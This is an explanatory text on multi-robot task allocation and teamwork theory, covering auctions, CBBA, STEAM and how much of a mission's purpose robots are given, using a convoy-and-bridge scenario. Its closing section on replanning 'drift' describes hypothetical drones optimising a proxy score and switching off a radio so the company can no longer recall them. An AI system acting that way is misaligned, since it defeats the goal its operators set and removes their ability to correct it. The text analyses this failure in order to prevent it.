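### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

Ordinary auctions need some way for everyone to agree on who won. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed a method for robots that can talk only to their neighbours and may disagree about the situation. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, alternates between bidding and comparing notes:

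1. Each robot builds a bundle. It adds the task that would raise its own score most, provided its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that task, and repeats this until the bundle is full or nothing more is worth adding.
2. It sends its neighbours a list of the highest known bid for every task, who made each bid, and how recent its information is.
3. If a neighbour's list shows a better bid for one of its tasks, it drops that task and everything it added to the bundle afterwards. It had scored those later tasks on the assumption that it would be doing the earlier one.
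4. The robots go back to step 1 until the lists stop changing.

Given the utilities at the bridge and a limit of one task per robot, both robots first choose the north. The wheeled robot's utility there is 8 and the drone's is 6, so the wheeled robot takes the north. The drone can do nothing useful in the south, so it stays idle. The robots agree on an allocation worth 8 out of a possible 12.

That is within the algorithm's guarantee, which is half of the optimal total. One condition of the guarantee is that a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because of the other tasks it holds. If *c*(*j* | *B*) is what task *j* adds to the score of a robot that already holds the set of tasks *B*, then for any further tasks *B′*,

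$$c(j \mid B) \ \ge\ c(j \mid B \cup B').$$

Mathematicians call this property diminishing marginal gain. It is easy to choose a score that violates it by accident. In the auction above, winning B greatly reduced the extra distance robot 2 had to travel for A, so a score of "value minus extra distance" doesn't have the property. A score that shrinks the later a robot arrives usually does.

The robots also need to score tasks from the same information. If they disagree about the situation, they can still reach a conflict-free allocation, but "half of the optimum" then has no clear meaning because they disagree about what the optimum is. Messages must also be able to travel from any robot to any other, through several neighbours if necessary. Brunet's thesis, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, uses the shape of the network to derive limits on how long agreement takes,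 so a long chain of robots settles more slowly than a tight cluster.

The Hungarian method is simpler and gives a better answer for three robots within radio range of the company's post, but CBBA is a better choice for a large team spread along a valley.

### What the team tries to minimize

None of these methods takes into account what the total is for. Suppose the robots have to inspect a series of culverts under the road before the convoy drives over them. They could minimize their total travel, which saves battery. They could also minimize the time at which the last robot finishes, or the average time until a robot reaches each culvert. Dias and colleagues suggest the first objective for exploring a planet, the second for clearing mines and the third for search and rescue.

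The convoy cannot set off until the robots have inspected the last culvert, so the time when the last robot finishes matters most. If the robots were delivering water to households instead, the average wait would matter more. The places, robots and map could be identical in both cases, so a planner would need to know the purpose to choose the right objective.

In a sequential auction, the designer changes the objective by changing what the robots bid, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose one robot already has a 10 km route and could add a culvert for another 2 km, while an idle robot would have to drive 5 km to reach it. To minimize total travel, each robot bids the extra distance, and the busy robot wins with 2 km against 5 km. To minimize the latest finish, each bids the length of its whole route including the culvert, and the idle robot wins with 5 km against 12 km. To minimize the average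 wait, each bids the increase in the sum of its arrival times.

Dias and colleagues ran all three bidding rules on one simulated map and got three different allocations:

| Bidding rule | Total travel | Latest finish | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| For least total travel | 182.5 | 113.4 | 48.6 |
| For earliest finish | 218.1 | 93.9 | 46.0 |
| For shortest average wait | 269.3 | 109.4 | 45.2 |

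The least-travel allocation would keep a convoy waiting 21 percent longer than the quickest one. The allocation with the shortest average wait requires 48 percent more travel than the least-travel allocation, which is worthwhile only if somebody is waiting at each stop.

These bidding rules are approximations. In *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005) proved the first performance guarantees for a range of such rules and objectives. If the robots bid to minimize total travel, it never exceeds twice the optimum, but the guarantee for when the last robot finishes gets weaker as the team grows. Typical results are much better than guaranteed. In tests by Dias and colleagues with two robots and ten scattered targets, the rules came within 2 percent of the least total travel, 7 percent of the shortest average wait and 15 percent of the earliest possible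 finish.

A planner without a suitable objective can divide the work very unevenly. Bookless and Callow, in *Using PDDL Based Automated Planners*, had two off-the-shelf planners divide a search of 64 squares among six simulated drones. One planner took 4 seconds and gave most of the searching to a single drone, while three others searched only the squares they started on. The other took 79 seconds and gave each drone between 11 and 14 moves. Both plans were valid and searched the whole area, but the second would finish the search much sooner.

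For the convoy, the objective that best fits the purpose is probably to minimize travel among the allocations that meet the deadline. Minimizing the latest finish time fits less well. The trucks reach the bridge at 17:45, so finishing the culverts at 16:30 is no better for them than finishing at 17:00, as long as the road ahead of them is clear in time.

### Two scouts and three tasks

A suitable objective does not help if the software values the tasks separately when they only work together. Suppose the team is down to two scouts, and each can do one task. The operator has given watching the north approach a value of 5, watching the south approach 5, and inspecting a supply depot 6. Let *n*, *s* and *d* be 1 if a scout does the task and 0 if nobody does. The software maximizes

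$$5n + 5s + 6d \quad \text{with} \quad n + s + d \le 2.$$

It picks the depot and one approach, for a total of 11.

Now suppose the convoy can cross only if scouts are watching both approaches. One watched approach is then worth nothing, and the real value is

$$10ns + 6d.$$

| Choice | Values added separately | Value to the convoy and the depot |
|---|---|---|
| North and south | 10 | 10 |
| Depot and north | 11 | 6 |
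| Depot and south | 11 | 6 |

The software has given up a crossing worth 10 for a depot inspection worth 6, and sent a scout to watch a road that no convoy will use. A better algorithm would not help, because the depot and one approach have the highest total value under the scores provided. The Hungarian method, a sequential auction and CBBA all choose that pair. Somebody lost the purpose earlier, by turning "watch both approaches so that the convoy can cross" into two separate entries worth 5 each.

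CBBA's guarantee does not cover this mistake either. In this example, the depot plan is worth 60 percent of the best one, but the share can be lower. If three roads met at the bridge and the team had three scouts, the software would choose the depot and two roads for a total of 16, instead of three roads for 15. The chosen plan would really be worth 6 and the three-road plan 15, so the team would get only 40 percent of the optimum. With more roads, it would get even less.

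An operator could raise the value of each approach to 7, but this solves the problem only while both scouts are working. The two approaches then add up to 14, which is more than the 13 for the depot and one approach. If one scout breaks down, the software will send the other to watch one approach for 7 instead of inspecting the depot for 6, even though watching only one approach is still worth nothing.

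Gerkey and Matarić exclude this kind of problem from their eight classes, which assume independent tasks. Korsah, Stentz and Dias later wrote *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* partly to cover it. Their taxonomy adds a scale that runs from no dependence, through dependence on a robot's own schedule, to dependence on other robots' schedules. The two scouts belong in the last group, since what one achieves in the north depends on what the other is doing in the south.

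### Selling the pair as one task

The obvious fix is to replace the two entries with a single task, "watch both approaches", that needs two robots and is worth 10. The software then compares 10 with 6 and chooses correctly. If one scout breaks down, the other can't do the joint task alone, so it goes to the depot.

In the auction literature, "bundle" usually means something else, which could mislead an operator looking for a ready-made tool. In a combinatorial auction, each robot bids on sets of tasks it would do alone, so its bids can reflect savings such as visiting two neighbouring culverts in one trip. Dias and colleagues tested this with three robots and 20 targets in five clusters. Bidding on each target separately gave a total distance of 427. Bidding on every set of up to three targets reduced it to 248 but took about 20,500 bids. Bidding only on sensible clusters reduced it to 184,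 about the optimum, with about 1,100 bids. In *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues describe a compromise, a sequential auction that assigns several tasks per round, in which the number of bids per robot in each round does not depend on the number of tasks.

Neither version helps two scouts that can do only one task each, because no single scout can bid on both approaches. They need a coalition bid, in which a group of robots offers to do a task together. Dias and colleagues mention a treasure-hunting system in which the robots agree on a joint plan before sending the auctioneer a bid. At the bridge, the two scouts would bid together for the 10.

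The drawback is that the problem moves into one of the harder classes. Three robots can form only three pairs, but 20 robots can form more than a million groups, and somebody has to estimate what each group could achieve. Gerkey and Matarić suggest ruling out unlikely groups in advance, for example any that include robots more than 50 metres apart. This limit would be sensible for pushing a tree off the road, but at the bridge it could exclude the pair that the convoy needs, since the scouts may start at opposite ends.

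Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, keep the tasks separate but include the link between them in the software. In their extension of CBBA, the value of one task can depend on whether a robot has taken another, or on the relative timing of the two. A robot can then bid pessimistically, waiting until the other task has a winner, or optimistically, bidding as though another robot will take the other task and withdrawing if none does. If both scouts at the bridge bid pessimistically, they would wait for each other forever, so at least one has to bid optimistically.

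A person can also break the deadlock. In 2025 Guillet, Grand and Lesire presented a version of CBBA in which one participant can bid on behalf of others, so control can range from fully decentralized to fully human. An operator who knows why both approaches matter could place both bids and let the software allocate the other tasks. The method kept CBBA's solution quality in simulation, but breaking the deadlock this way depends on the operator noticing that the two tasks belong together.

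### Auctioning the higher-level task

Joint tasks still leave one decision with whoever wrote the list, namely that the way to help the convoy is to put one robot on each road. Zlot and Stentz (2006), in *Market-based Multirobot Coordination for Complex Tasks*, let the robots reconsider that too. Their auction sells a task tree, with a large task at the top and the smaller tasks that would accomplish it underneath. It works roughly like this:

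1. A robot offers its tree for sale, including its own estimate of what each part would cost.
2. The other robots estimate what the same tasks would cost them.
3. For the larger tasks, they also work out their own ways of doing them, and bid on whichever version is cheaper.
4. The auctioneer accepts the cheapest combination of bids that accomplishes the top task, which may mean selling the whole task to one robot or its parts to several.
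5. A winner can offer its new tree for sale in turn.

In an example from Dias and colleagues, robot 1 plans to survey an area from observation points A and B at a cost of $40. Robot 2 is better placed to use points C and D and can survey the same area for $25, so it wins the whole job. Robot 3 then offers to cover C for $11. Robot 2 keeps D at a cost of $10, which brings the total for the survey down to $21. If robot 1 had offered only the tasks "go to A" and "go to B", the other robots could not have suggested C and D.

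At the bridge, the task up for auction would be to watch the approaches, and its value of 10 would be assigned to the top of the tree. Suppose one scout has a camera on a mast and can see far enough along both roads from the middle of the bridge. It could take on the whole task alone, leaving the other scout free for the depot. The team would then achieve a value of 16, which it could not have done with either the original list or the joint two-robot task.

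Zlot and Stentz compared their auction with existing allocation methods in simulated reconnaissance and ran it on an indoor and an outdoor robot team. The extra freedom takes computing time, though that shouldn't matter much for three robots. Zlot examines this trade-off in his thesis, *An Auction-Based Approach to Complex Task Allocation for Multirobot Teams*.

A task tree resembles the nesting diagram with its tasks traded in a market, and it is the closest of these methods to nested intent. But the robots must keep the links between tasks after a sale. If the winner sells "watch south" to another robot as an ordinary task worth 5, the buyer has no record that watching the north is useless without it, and may later drop it for the depot.

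### When messages go missing

All these methods need the robots to exchange messages, and radio works poorly in a river valley. Dias and colleagues report a test in which a team had 23 places to visit and lost a growing share of its messages. With a good connection, the robots travelled 121 metres and completed 21 tasks. They travelled 140 metres when a fifth of the messages were lost, and between 149 and 162 metres at every higher rate of loss. At 60 percent loss, they completed about 25 visits to the 23 places, so they must have repeated some. With no messages, they still completed 21 tasks but travelled 31 percent further than with a good connection.

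Losing contact wasted effort but did surprisingly little harm to the result. A central controller may cope less well, since in a 2026 simulation by Rizzo and colleagues, a worse link reduced the area surveyed.

Losing contact does more harm when tasks are linked than when machines are working through a list of places to visit, where a repeat visit only wastes battery. If the two scouts lose contact before agreeing who goes where, and each picks a road at random, they will choose the same one half the time. Their average result is then worth 5, less than a depot inspection. A default agreed before launch, such as the first scout taking the north road and the second the south, restores the full 10.

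The default fails if the silent scout has broken down. Dias and colleagues advise a team to confirm a suspected breakdown before dividing up the missing robot's tasks, but the surviving scout may have no way to do that. Let *q* be the probability that its partner is in place and can still report to the convoy. Staying at its own approach is worth 10*q* on average, and leaving for the depot is worth 6, so the surviving scout should stay as long as *q* is above 0.6. A scout given only its own task would value staying at 5 and the depot at 6, so it would leave as soon as the software let it choose again, even if *q* were 1.

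## Deciding how much of the higher purpose each machine is given

A robot scout whose partner goes silent has a reason to stay at its post only if its software records why both approaches matter. Someone has to decide before launch how much of that reasoning to load onto the robots. They can have the task alone, the task with the company's purpose, the task with both the company's and the battalion's purposes, or the whole tree of goals, which also shows what the other units are doing.

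Suppose the bridge washes out at 16:30, while the drone is watching the north approach and the wheeled robot is watching the south. The two can still exchange messages, but they may have lost their link to the company and the convoy.

| What the robots have | Link up | Link down |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | They keep watching. The company sees the collapse on their video and sends new orders. | They watch two useless roads until their batteries run low. |
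| Task and company's purpose | They report that the convoy cannot cross here, and wait for orders. | They stop watching. A convoy that arrives at 17:45 can no longer be over the river by 18:00, so they have nothing left to work towards. |
| Task and both purposes | They report, and suggest testing the ford. | They have a reason to split up. The wheeled robot could test the ford while the drone waits to direct the convoy there. |
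| Whole tree | They can also fit their suggestion around the other units. | They can also see whether the original plan put another unit at the ford. |

While the link is up, the company can supply any purpose the robots lack, so withholding it only causes a delay while the company notices and replies. If the link goes down, the robots have only what someone loaded earlier. Even if the wheeled robot were allowed to leave without an order, it would have no basis for deciding to leave without the battalion's purpose.

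### The case for hiding the purpose

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, give a good reason to tell subordinates very little. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their system has several levels of software "managers", each setting tasks for the level below, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

The system follows two rules, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for reaching its assigned subgoal, whether or not this helps the level above. A sub-manager that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if it achieves the manager's own goal by accident. Under information hiding, a sub-manager has no information about its manager's task. At the bridge, a robot trained this way would receive its full reward for watching the roads after the collapse and none for finding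 a way across the river.

This simplifies learning in two ways. The lower levels can practise carrying out orders while the upper levels are still giving bad ones, and they have fewer situations to learn about. In Dayan and Hinton's test maze, most managers had five possible commands: the four compass directions and "search here". A sub-manager that distinguishes 100 places therefore has 500 combinations of place and command to learn. If it also had to consider the command its manager had received, it would have 2,500.

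They compared the system with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method without levels, in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted moves on impossible commands, but it then learned to reach the goal much faster. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the advantage means little. *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies For Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extended the idea to one manager with several workers acting at the same time, which is closer to a robot team.

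Feudal learning is the reverse of nested intent. An army explains the purpose of an order so that a subordinate can depart from it when it no longer makes sense, while a feudal manager rewards the subordinate for carrying it out anyway. That works if the manager can always give a better order, as it can in the maze, where control returns to a manager whenever the situation changes at its level. A commander can't send a new order to a company that has lost its radio link.

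Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager that knew the task one level further up could sometimes usefully bypass its manager. But they object that if every level had this knowledge, each would face a problem as large as the whole. This objection matters less for a robot that plans from a model, because it doesn't have to practise every combination in advance. A sensible compromise would be to use feudal training for skills such as driving, and give the higher purpose to the software that chooses between them.

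### The duty to tell teammates

The auctions in the previous section divide work among the robots without giving them its purpose. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) describes classical methods of this kind as coordinating behavior "without a shared representation of why". Theories of teamwork try to describe this missing representation.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they aren't doing anything together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write that "individual intentions do not a convoy make." Suppose driver A agrees to lead driver B until B knows the way home, and each intends to do his part for as long as the other does. If A realizes he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to continue and may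 speed away. Even if both are considerate, B may see A make a turn and wrongly conclude A has given up.

Their solution is the joint persistent goal. It depends on mutual belief, which means that everyone believes something, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on. A team has a joint persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, if:

1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
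2. They mutually believe that they all want it to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because *q* is false), each member either keeps *p* as a goal or, having privately discovered that it is over, is committed to letting the whole team know.

The last condition creates the duty to tell teammates. Levesque and his co-authors stated this duty for goals that are achieved or impossible. Tambe's restatement in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), which the third condition above follows, adds irrelevant goals, the case that applies at the bridge. Let *p* be "both approaches are watched until the last truck is across" and *q* be "the convoy can cross here". The collapse makes *p* irrelevant by making *q* false. It doesn't achieve *p* or make watching impossible, since the robots could watch those roads all night. Robots that have only the task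 have no *q* to check, so the collapse doesn't release them from their commitment.

The reasons can form a chain. The team watches the roads because the convoy can cross here, and the convoy crosses because the town needs supplies. If the convoy can no longer cross here, the town still needs supplies, so the team can look for another way to get them there. The theory covers only the commitment and the message, so the planner still has to find the ford.

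Under a joint persistent goal, the scout with the silent partner also can't drop the goal just because it suspects that its partner has done so, and it can rely on its partner to report if the work becomes pointless. But this reliance makes sense only if reports get through. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the team can always reach mutual belief eventually, and suggest building an expiry date into *q* so that the commitment can end. For the bridge, "until the last truck is across or 18:30, whichever comes first" would stop a scout from waiting indefinitely.

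The requirement for mutual belief is also slightly too strong. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that agents can act jointly without it. They instead propose a variant tied to the agents' actions and prove that it is, in a sense, both necessary and sufficient. The variant is useful for robots with a poor link, whose messages arrive at different times.

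### Wanting a teammate to succeed

SharedPlans, the other main theory, builds teamwork from the intentions of individuals. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. An agent that intends to do a task must work out how to do it and believe it can succeed. An agent that intends that a teammate succeed leaves the task to the teammate, but avoids getting in the way, may offer help, and passes on useful information.

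In their example, Kate and Dan are making dinner, Kate the appetizer and Dan the lasagna. If Kate intends only that they make dinner, she may take the one lasagna pan for her appetizer, reasoning that Dan could make spaghetti instead. So she must also intend that Dan be able to make the lasagna. Likewise, if a wheeled robot intends that the drone be able to watch the north road, it will leave their shared radio channel free when the drone needs to send video.

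In Grosz and Kraus's example, Kate doesn't need to know Dan's lasagna recipe. She only has to believe that he has one that will work, because sharing every detail would take an enormous amount of communication. But if she doesn't know the lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all. Grosz and Kraus let designers decide how much detail to share, and expect them to require more where an unforeseen conflict would have serious consequences.

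This is an argument against giving every robot the whole tree, and SharedPlans theory doesn't require agents to share their higher purposes. Kate and Dan may be making a lasagna together, Kate because she is hungry and Dan because he wants company. Their different reasons don't matter unless the lasagna burns. Then Kate might want a takeaway, while Dan might prefer to start again together. Nested intent is mainly meant for cases like this, where the original plan has failed, so a team that has to replan needs more agreement than a SharedPlan requires.

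Grosz and Kraus also allow a group to contract out a task. If Kate and Dan hire someone to redo their floors, the contractor is outside the group and needn't care about the rest of the renovation. A fixed camera on a pole at the bridge could be a contractor in this sense. It can't go anywhere else, so the town's need for water wouldn't change what it does.

### STEAM and the lost helicopters

In 1997 Tambe published a working system based mainly on joint persistent goals, with some ideas from SharedPlans. He called it STEAM, a "Shell for TEAMwork". It came out of trouble with simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. Each pilot was a separate program, and the programmers had written specific rules for coordinating them. The rules were adequate for two or three pilots, but larger teams and more complex missions in 1995 and 1996 produced a series of failures:

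| What went wrong | What STEAM does about it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone | A pilot must tell the team before ending a team task |
| One pilot removed a threat on the route but told nobody, so the team planned a needless detour | The pilot must report that the detour is irrelevant |
| One pilot processed its orders first and set off alone | Everyone commits to a team task before anyone starts |
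| Some pilots were busy and missed their instructions | As above |
| Radio interference wiped out a commander's first message, and the company waited indefinitely | The leader repeats the message until the others answer |
| The only scout crashed, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report | The team infers that the task has failed and goes home |
| Only a scout survived to the holding area, where it waited for a company that no longer existed | As above |
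| The orders named no scout, so everyone waited | Another subteam volunteers |
| Every pilot ran out of ammunition, but the company did not infer that its mission was over | Pilots report that they cannot do their part, and the team draws the conclusion |

In four of the nine failures, helicopters ended up waiting indefinitely for something that could no longer happen. The programmers first tried adding a rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing.

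STEAM gives every pilot an explicit tree of the team's tasks. To start a team task, the leader broadcasts a request and the others confirm in turn. To end one, a pilot has to update the team's shared beliefs with a message that includes whatever the next task needs, such as an obstacle's position.

The designer also records how the members' roles combine. In an AND-combination, every role is necessary, as it is for watching the two roads. If the wheeled robot broke down, STEAM would infer that the team could no longer watch both roads, and it would look for a substitute. It would rule out the drone, which is already doing a necessary job, but it might choose the robot waiting at the company's post. That would repair the task but undermine the battalion's purpose, because the robot was there in case someone had to test the ford. STEAM could avoid this only if someone had recorded the standby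 job as critical.

Telling everyone everything would overload the radio, so a STEAM agent weighs each message first. Let τ be the probability that its teammates don't already know a fact, *C*ₘₜ the penalty if they act without knowing it, and *C*꜀ the cost of the message. The agent sends the message if

$$\tau\, C_{mt} > C_c.$$

Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 2. The wheeled robot sees the bridge fall, and there is a 30 percent chance that the drone has missed it, with a penalty of 50 if it has. The expected penalty for staying silent is 15, which is more than 2, so the robot sends the message. It doesn't report passing a milestone if the chance is 10 percent and the penalty is 5, because the expected penalty is then only 0.5. STEAM itself used only low, medium and high values. A more detailed version allows for uncertainty about whether the task is over, and lets an agent send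 a warning instead of calling the task off.

Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters under six sets of conditions. The "balanced" team used the message rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team sent only the most important messages. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six sets of conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way even under normal conditions. In a separate test with escort and transport helicopters, a reckless team managed with one or two messages but performed badly when the transports arrived late.

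STEAM's 283 rules worked unchanged in the escort mission, and 110 of them were useful in simulated soccer. Its teams took part in about ten large exercises and received favorable reviews from expert pilots.

These results support giving robots a shared model of their own team's work, but they are weaker evidence for nested intent. All three teams in the comparison had the teamwork model and differed only in how much they communicated, and Tambe doesn't give success rates for the older pilots. The pilots' tree of tasks also stopped at their own mission and didn't include the purpose of the headquarters above them.

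### When telling everyone is a waste

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, later tested how close STEAM's messaging came to optimal. In their simulation, a transport helicopter flies low and slowly to avoid a radar. Its escort destroys the radar and must decide whether to tell the transport. They varied the penalty for sending a message and the chance that the transport would notice on its own, then compared each messaging rule with the best choice the escort could make at that moment.

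| Rule | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| STEAM, low penalty for poor coordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |

STEAM lost about half as much as the fixed rules, but it tended to send too many messages when each one carried a high penalty and the transport was unlikely to notice the event. For instance, telling a transport that has nearly arrived gains very little. In many of the cases tested, the best policy sometimes left the team without mutual belief, so the duty to tell works better as a default than as an absolute rule.

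Under the best policy, if the transport was likely to have noticed, the escort waited one step to see whether the transport sped up, and sent the message only if it didn't. The drone could do the same by checking whether the wheeled robot had turned round.

Finding the best policy is much harder for larger teams. Pynadath and Tambe proved that the general problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Free communication makes the problem easier, but it is still hard in general. STEAM's rule takes almost no time to apply, so it may be a reasonable choice even where it sends a few unnecessary messages.

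### What sharing costs

A higher purpose gives a planner more to consider. The task "watch the north approach" allows a few useful actions, while "get supplies to the town" requires the planner to consider the ford, the river track and the convoy's speed. The extra planning is no problem for three robots, but it could be for a large team that replans every few seconds.

Conflicting interpretations are probably a bigger problem. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) warns that writing a goal down does not ensure that people and software agents interpret it compatibly, or that it stays current. Suppose the link is down, and the drone's software interprets "nightfall" as sunset while the wheeled robot's interprets it as full darkness. The drone may decide that it is too late for the ford and fly home, leaving nobody to direct the convoy to the wheeled robot. Two robots given only their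 tasks would at least have acted predictably. Language models may not solve this problem. In benchmarks cited in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, agents based on them struggled to reason about their partners' beliefs and intentions. The robots should therefore load the same clock time for nightfall, and compare the plans they derive from it before they leave the company.

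Someone might also capture a robot and read its files. The task alone would reveal only that the robot was watching a bridge, which its position already shows. The company's purpose would reveal when a convoy was due, and the battalion's would reveal its cargo and destination, which would interest looters. The whole tree could reveal the position of every other unit. Tambe treats radio messages as a risk in hostile surroundings, but none of these teamwork studies measures the harm caused by a machine's capture. The German army used to tell only those who needed to know, partly for secrecy, and that practice makes more sense for a robot that may be left alone beside a road.

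An operator can reduce this risk by loading a contingency, such as "if the bridge fails, test the ford", instead of the reason behind it. This hides the convoy's cargo and still gets a robot to the ford. It doesn't help in situations the operator didn't foresee.

### Whether two levels is the right number

The usual reasons for stopping at two levels depend partly on human limits. Soldiers have to remember the intent, and too much information can make their decisions worse. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* cites research in which decisions improved with more information up to a point and then got worse, and it recommends sending detailed data up the chain of command and concise intent down.

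Computers can easily store a longer statement of purpose, but too much text may still hinder a language model. In the simulated city fire described earlier, a short summary worked better than the full history. However, that test concerned old observations, so it doesn't show that a third sentence of purpose would do harm.

Succession, the other likely reason for the rule, also applies to robots, though in a different form. A robot may have to replace its team's leader, and it then needs whatever purposes the leader was given.

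The two-level rule depends on where counting starts. The battalion is two levels above the team. But if a lead robot gives the others their tasks, the team's purpose is one level above each of them, the company's is two, and the battalion's is three. Applying the rule to each robot would then leave out the battalion's purpose, which is the only one that leads to the ford. Adding a layer of software shouldn't change what the robots need to know about the town.

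A better method is to suppose, in turn, that each assumption in the record is false, find the lowest purpose the team could still serve, and share everything up to that level with the team. If the bridge is out, that level is the battalion's purpose.

STEAM's rule for messages suggests a way to decide whether to go further. Sharing a purpose is worthwhile if

$$rL > K,$$

where *r* is the chance that a robot will need the purpose when nobody can send it, *L* is what the operation loses if the robot doesn't have it, and *K* is the cost of sharing it, including the risk of capture. Suppose the bridge has a 2 percent chance of failing, and a flood that takes the bridge also takes out the radio mast half the time. Then *r* is 0.01. If losing the delivery costs 100, the battalion's purpose is worth sharing for any cost below 1.

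Suppose the brigade above the battalion wants the supplies to keep people from abandoning the district. That purpose would matter if the town had already emptied, but a robot beside the river could do almost nothing in response. With *L* at 1 and the same *r*, the purpose is worth sharing only if the downside of sharing it is below 0.01. On these guesses, the drone and the wheeled robot should get the company's and battalion's purposes but not the brigade's, while a camera on a pole needs only its task.

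## How replanning on the spot can lose the purpose

A robot that has been given the right purposes may still make a new plan that doesn't serve them. When something changes, planning software usually picks the option with the best score, and that score may cover only the robot's own task. The robot can then do its own job better while making the town less likely to get its water.

### What counts as drift

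Suppose a machine could do *a* or *b*, and it does *b*. Let *s* be the score its software uses, *G* the event that the team achieves the higher purpose, and *K* everything the machine knew or could have found out in time. The choice is drift if

$$s(b) \ge s(a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid b, K) < P(G \mid a, K).$$

Usually *a* is the existing plan and *b* is a local change to it. But when the situation has changed, *b* can be the existing plan and *a* can be a change that the machine had the authority to make but didn't.

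Drift is therefore different from departing from the plan, which commander's intent exists to permit. At the bridge, all four combinations can occur:

| | The town's chances hold or improve | The town's chances fall |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps to its plan | The drone watches the north road while the bridge stands | The drone watches the same road after the bridge has gone |
| The robot changes its plan | The wheeled robot goes to test the ford, as the company has allowed | The drone moves for a better view and cuts off a teammate's radio |

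An operator who checks only whether the machines are following the plan will stop the useful trip to the ford and won't notice that watching the road is pointless.

Because of the *K* in the definition, bad luck doesn't count against a choice. If the drone moves to a better viewpoint and a tree then falls across the one stretch it can no longer see, the move was still reasonable. A lucky result also doesn't excuse a choice that made success less likely. It is often clear which of the two probabilities is larger, even though nobody knows either exactly.

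A poor first allocation can lose the purpose before any robot moves. Drift happens later, while the robots are replanning.

### Five ways to drift at the bridge

When a machine replans, it can keep pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the bridge collapses at 16:30 and the drone, whose task is still to watch the north road, replans to save its battery. It lands on a rock with a good view and switches off its long-range radio. It can now watch the road until midnight, so its score goes up. But without the bridge the road leads nowhere, and the company can no longer call the drone away to guide the convoy to the ford.

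Drift can also start with a proxy, a convenient measurement that stands in for the real goal. The drone should give the convoy timely warning of obstructions, but that is hard to score in flight, so a programmer might score the length of road in view instead. From 30 metres up, the drone sees 400 metres of road and can spot a fallen branch. The software sends it up to 120 metres because it scores higher there, with more than a kilometre of road in view, even though it can no longer spot the branch.

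A repair to one task can break a condition that a neighbour needs. Suppose trees block the wheeled robot's radio, so the drone relays its messages to the convoy. The team succeeds only if it watches the north, watches the south and keeps the relay working. If the chances of these are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and they are independent, the team's chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.513.$$

The drone then moves behind a ridge, where it has a much better view of the north road. Its own figure rises to 0.9, but the relay's falls to 0.5:

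$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.405.$$

The move made the drone 50% better at its task but the team about a fifth less likely to succeed. It would have helped only if the relay's chance of success had stayed above about 0.63. Moving could still have been the right choice, because a spot with 0.75 for the view and 0.9 for the relay would have raised the team's chance to about 0.61.

Treating the two views and the radio as independent is a strong assumption, since one storm could spoil all three. In the extreme case, where their failures overlap as much as their separate chances allow, the team's chance of success equals that of its weakest part. The move would then lower the team's chance from 0.6 to 0.5, so it would still be a mistake.

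Each robot in this example works as its designer intended, so inspecting the robots one at a time wouldn't find the fault. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, makes the general point that accidents can come from interactions among controllers that all work as designed.

Machines can also make incompatible plans because they have different information about the situation. Suppose the company's contingency plan sends the wheeled robot to the ford and keeps the drone at the bridge to meet the convoy. The bridge falls, and the link between the two robots drops for a minute. The drone's software treats the lost link as the loss of the wheeled robot and sends the drone to the ford in its place. The wheeled robot is undamaged and also heads for the ford, following the contingency plan, so neither robot will be at the bridge when the convoy arrives at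 17:45. One message between the robots would have prevented this, and the drone could have received it by waiting for the link to return.

Language models have trouble reasoning about their partners' beliefs, which matters most in situations like this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark based on the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi, in which the models did well where everyone clearly shared the same knowledge.

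Finally, a purpose can disappear as one agent summarizes it for the next. The order might pass down like this:

1. The operator's paragraph: the convoy has to cross by 18:00 so that the town has supplies before nightfall, and if it can't meet both times, reaching the town matters more.
2. The planning agent's version: watch both approaches so that the convoy can cross by 18:00.
3. The lead robot's version: watch both approaches until 18:00.
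4. The drone's version: hold position until 18:00.

Each summary fairly shortens the one before. But if the convoy is late and trucks are still crossing at 18:05, the drone has already left, because the sentence that would have kept it there was dropped at the first step. Even if each handover has a 90 percent chance of preserving that sentence, the chance that it remains after three handovers is only 73 percent.

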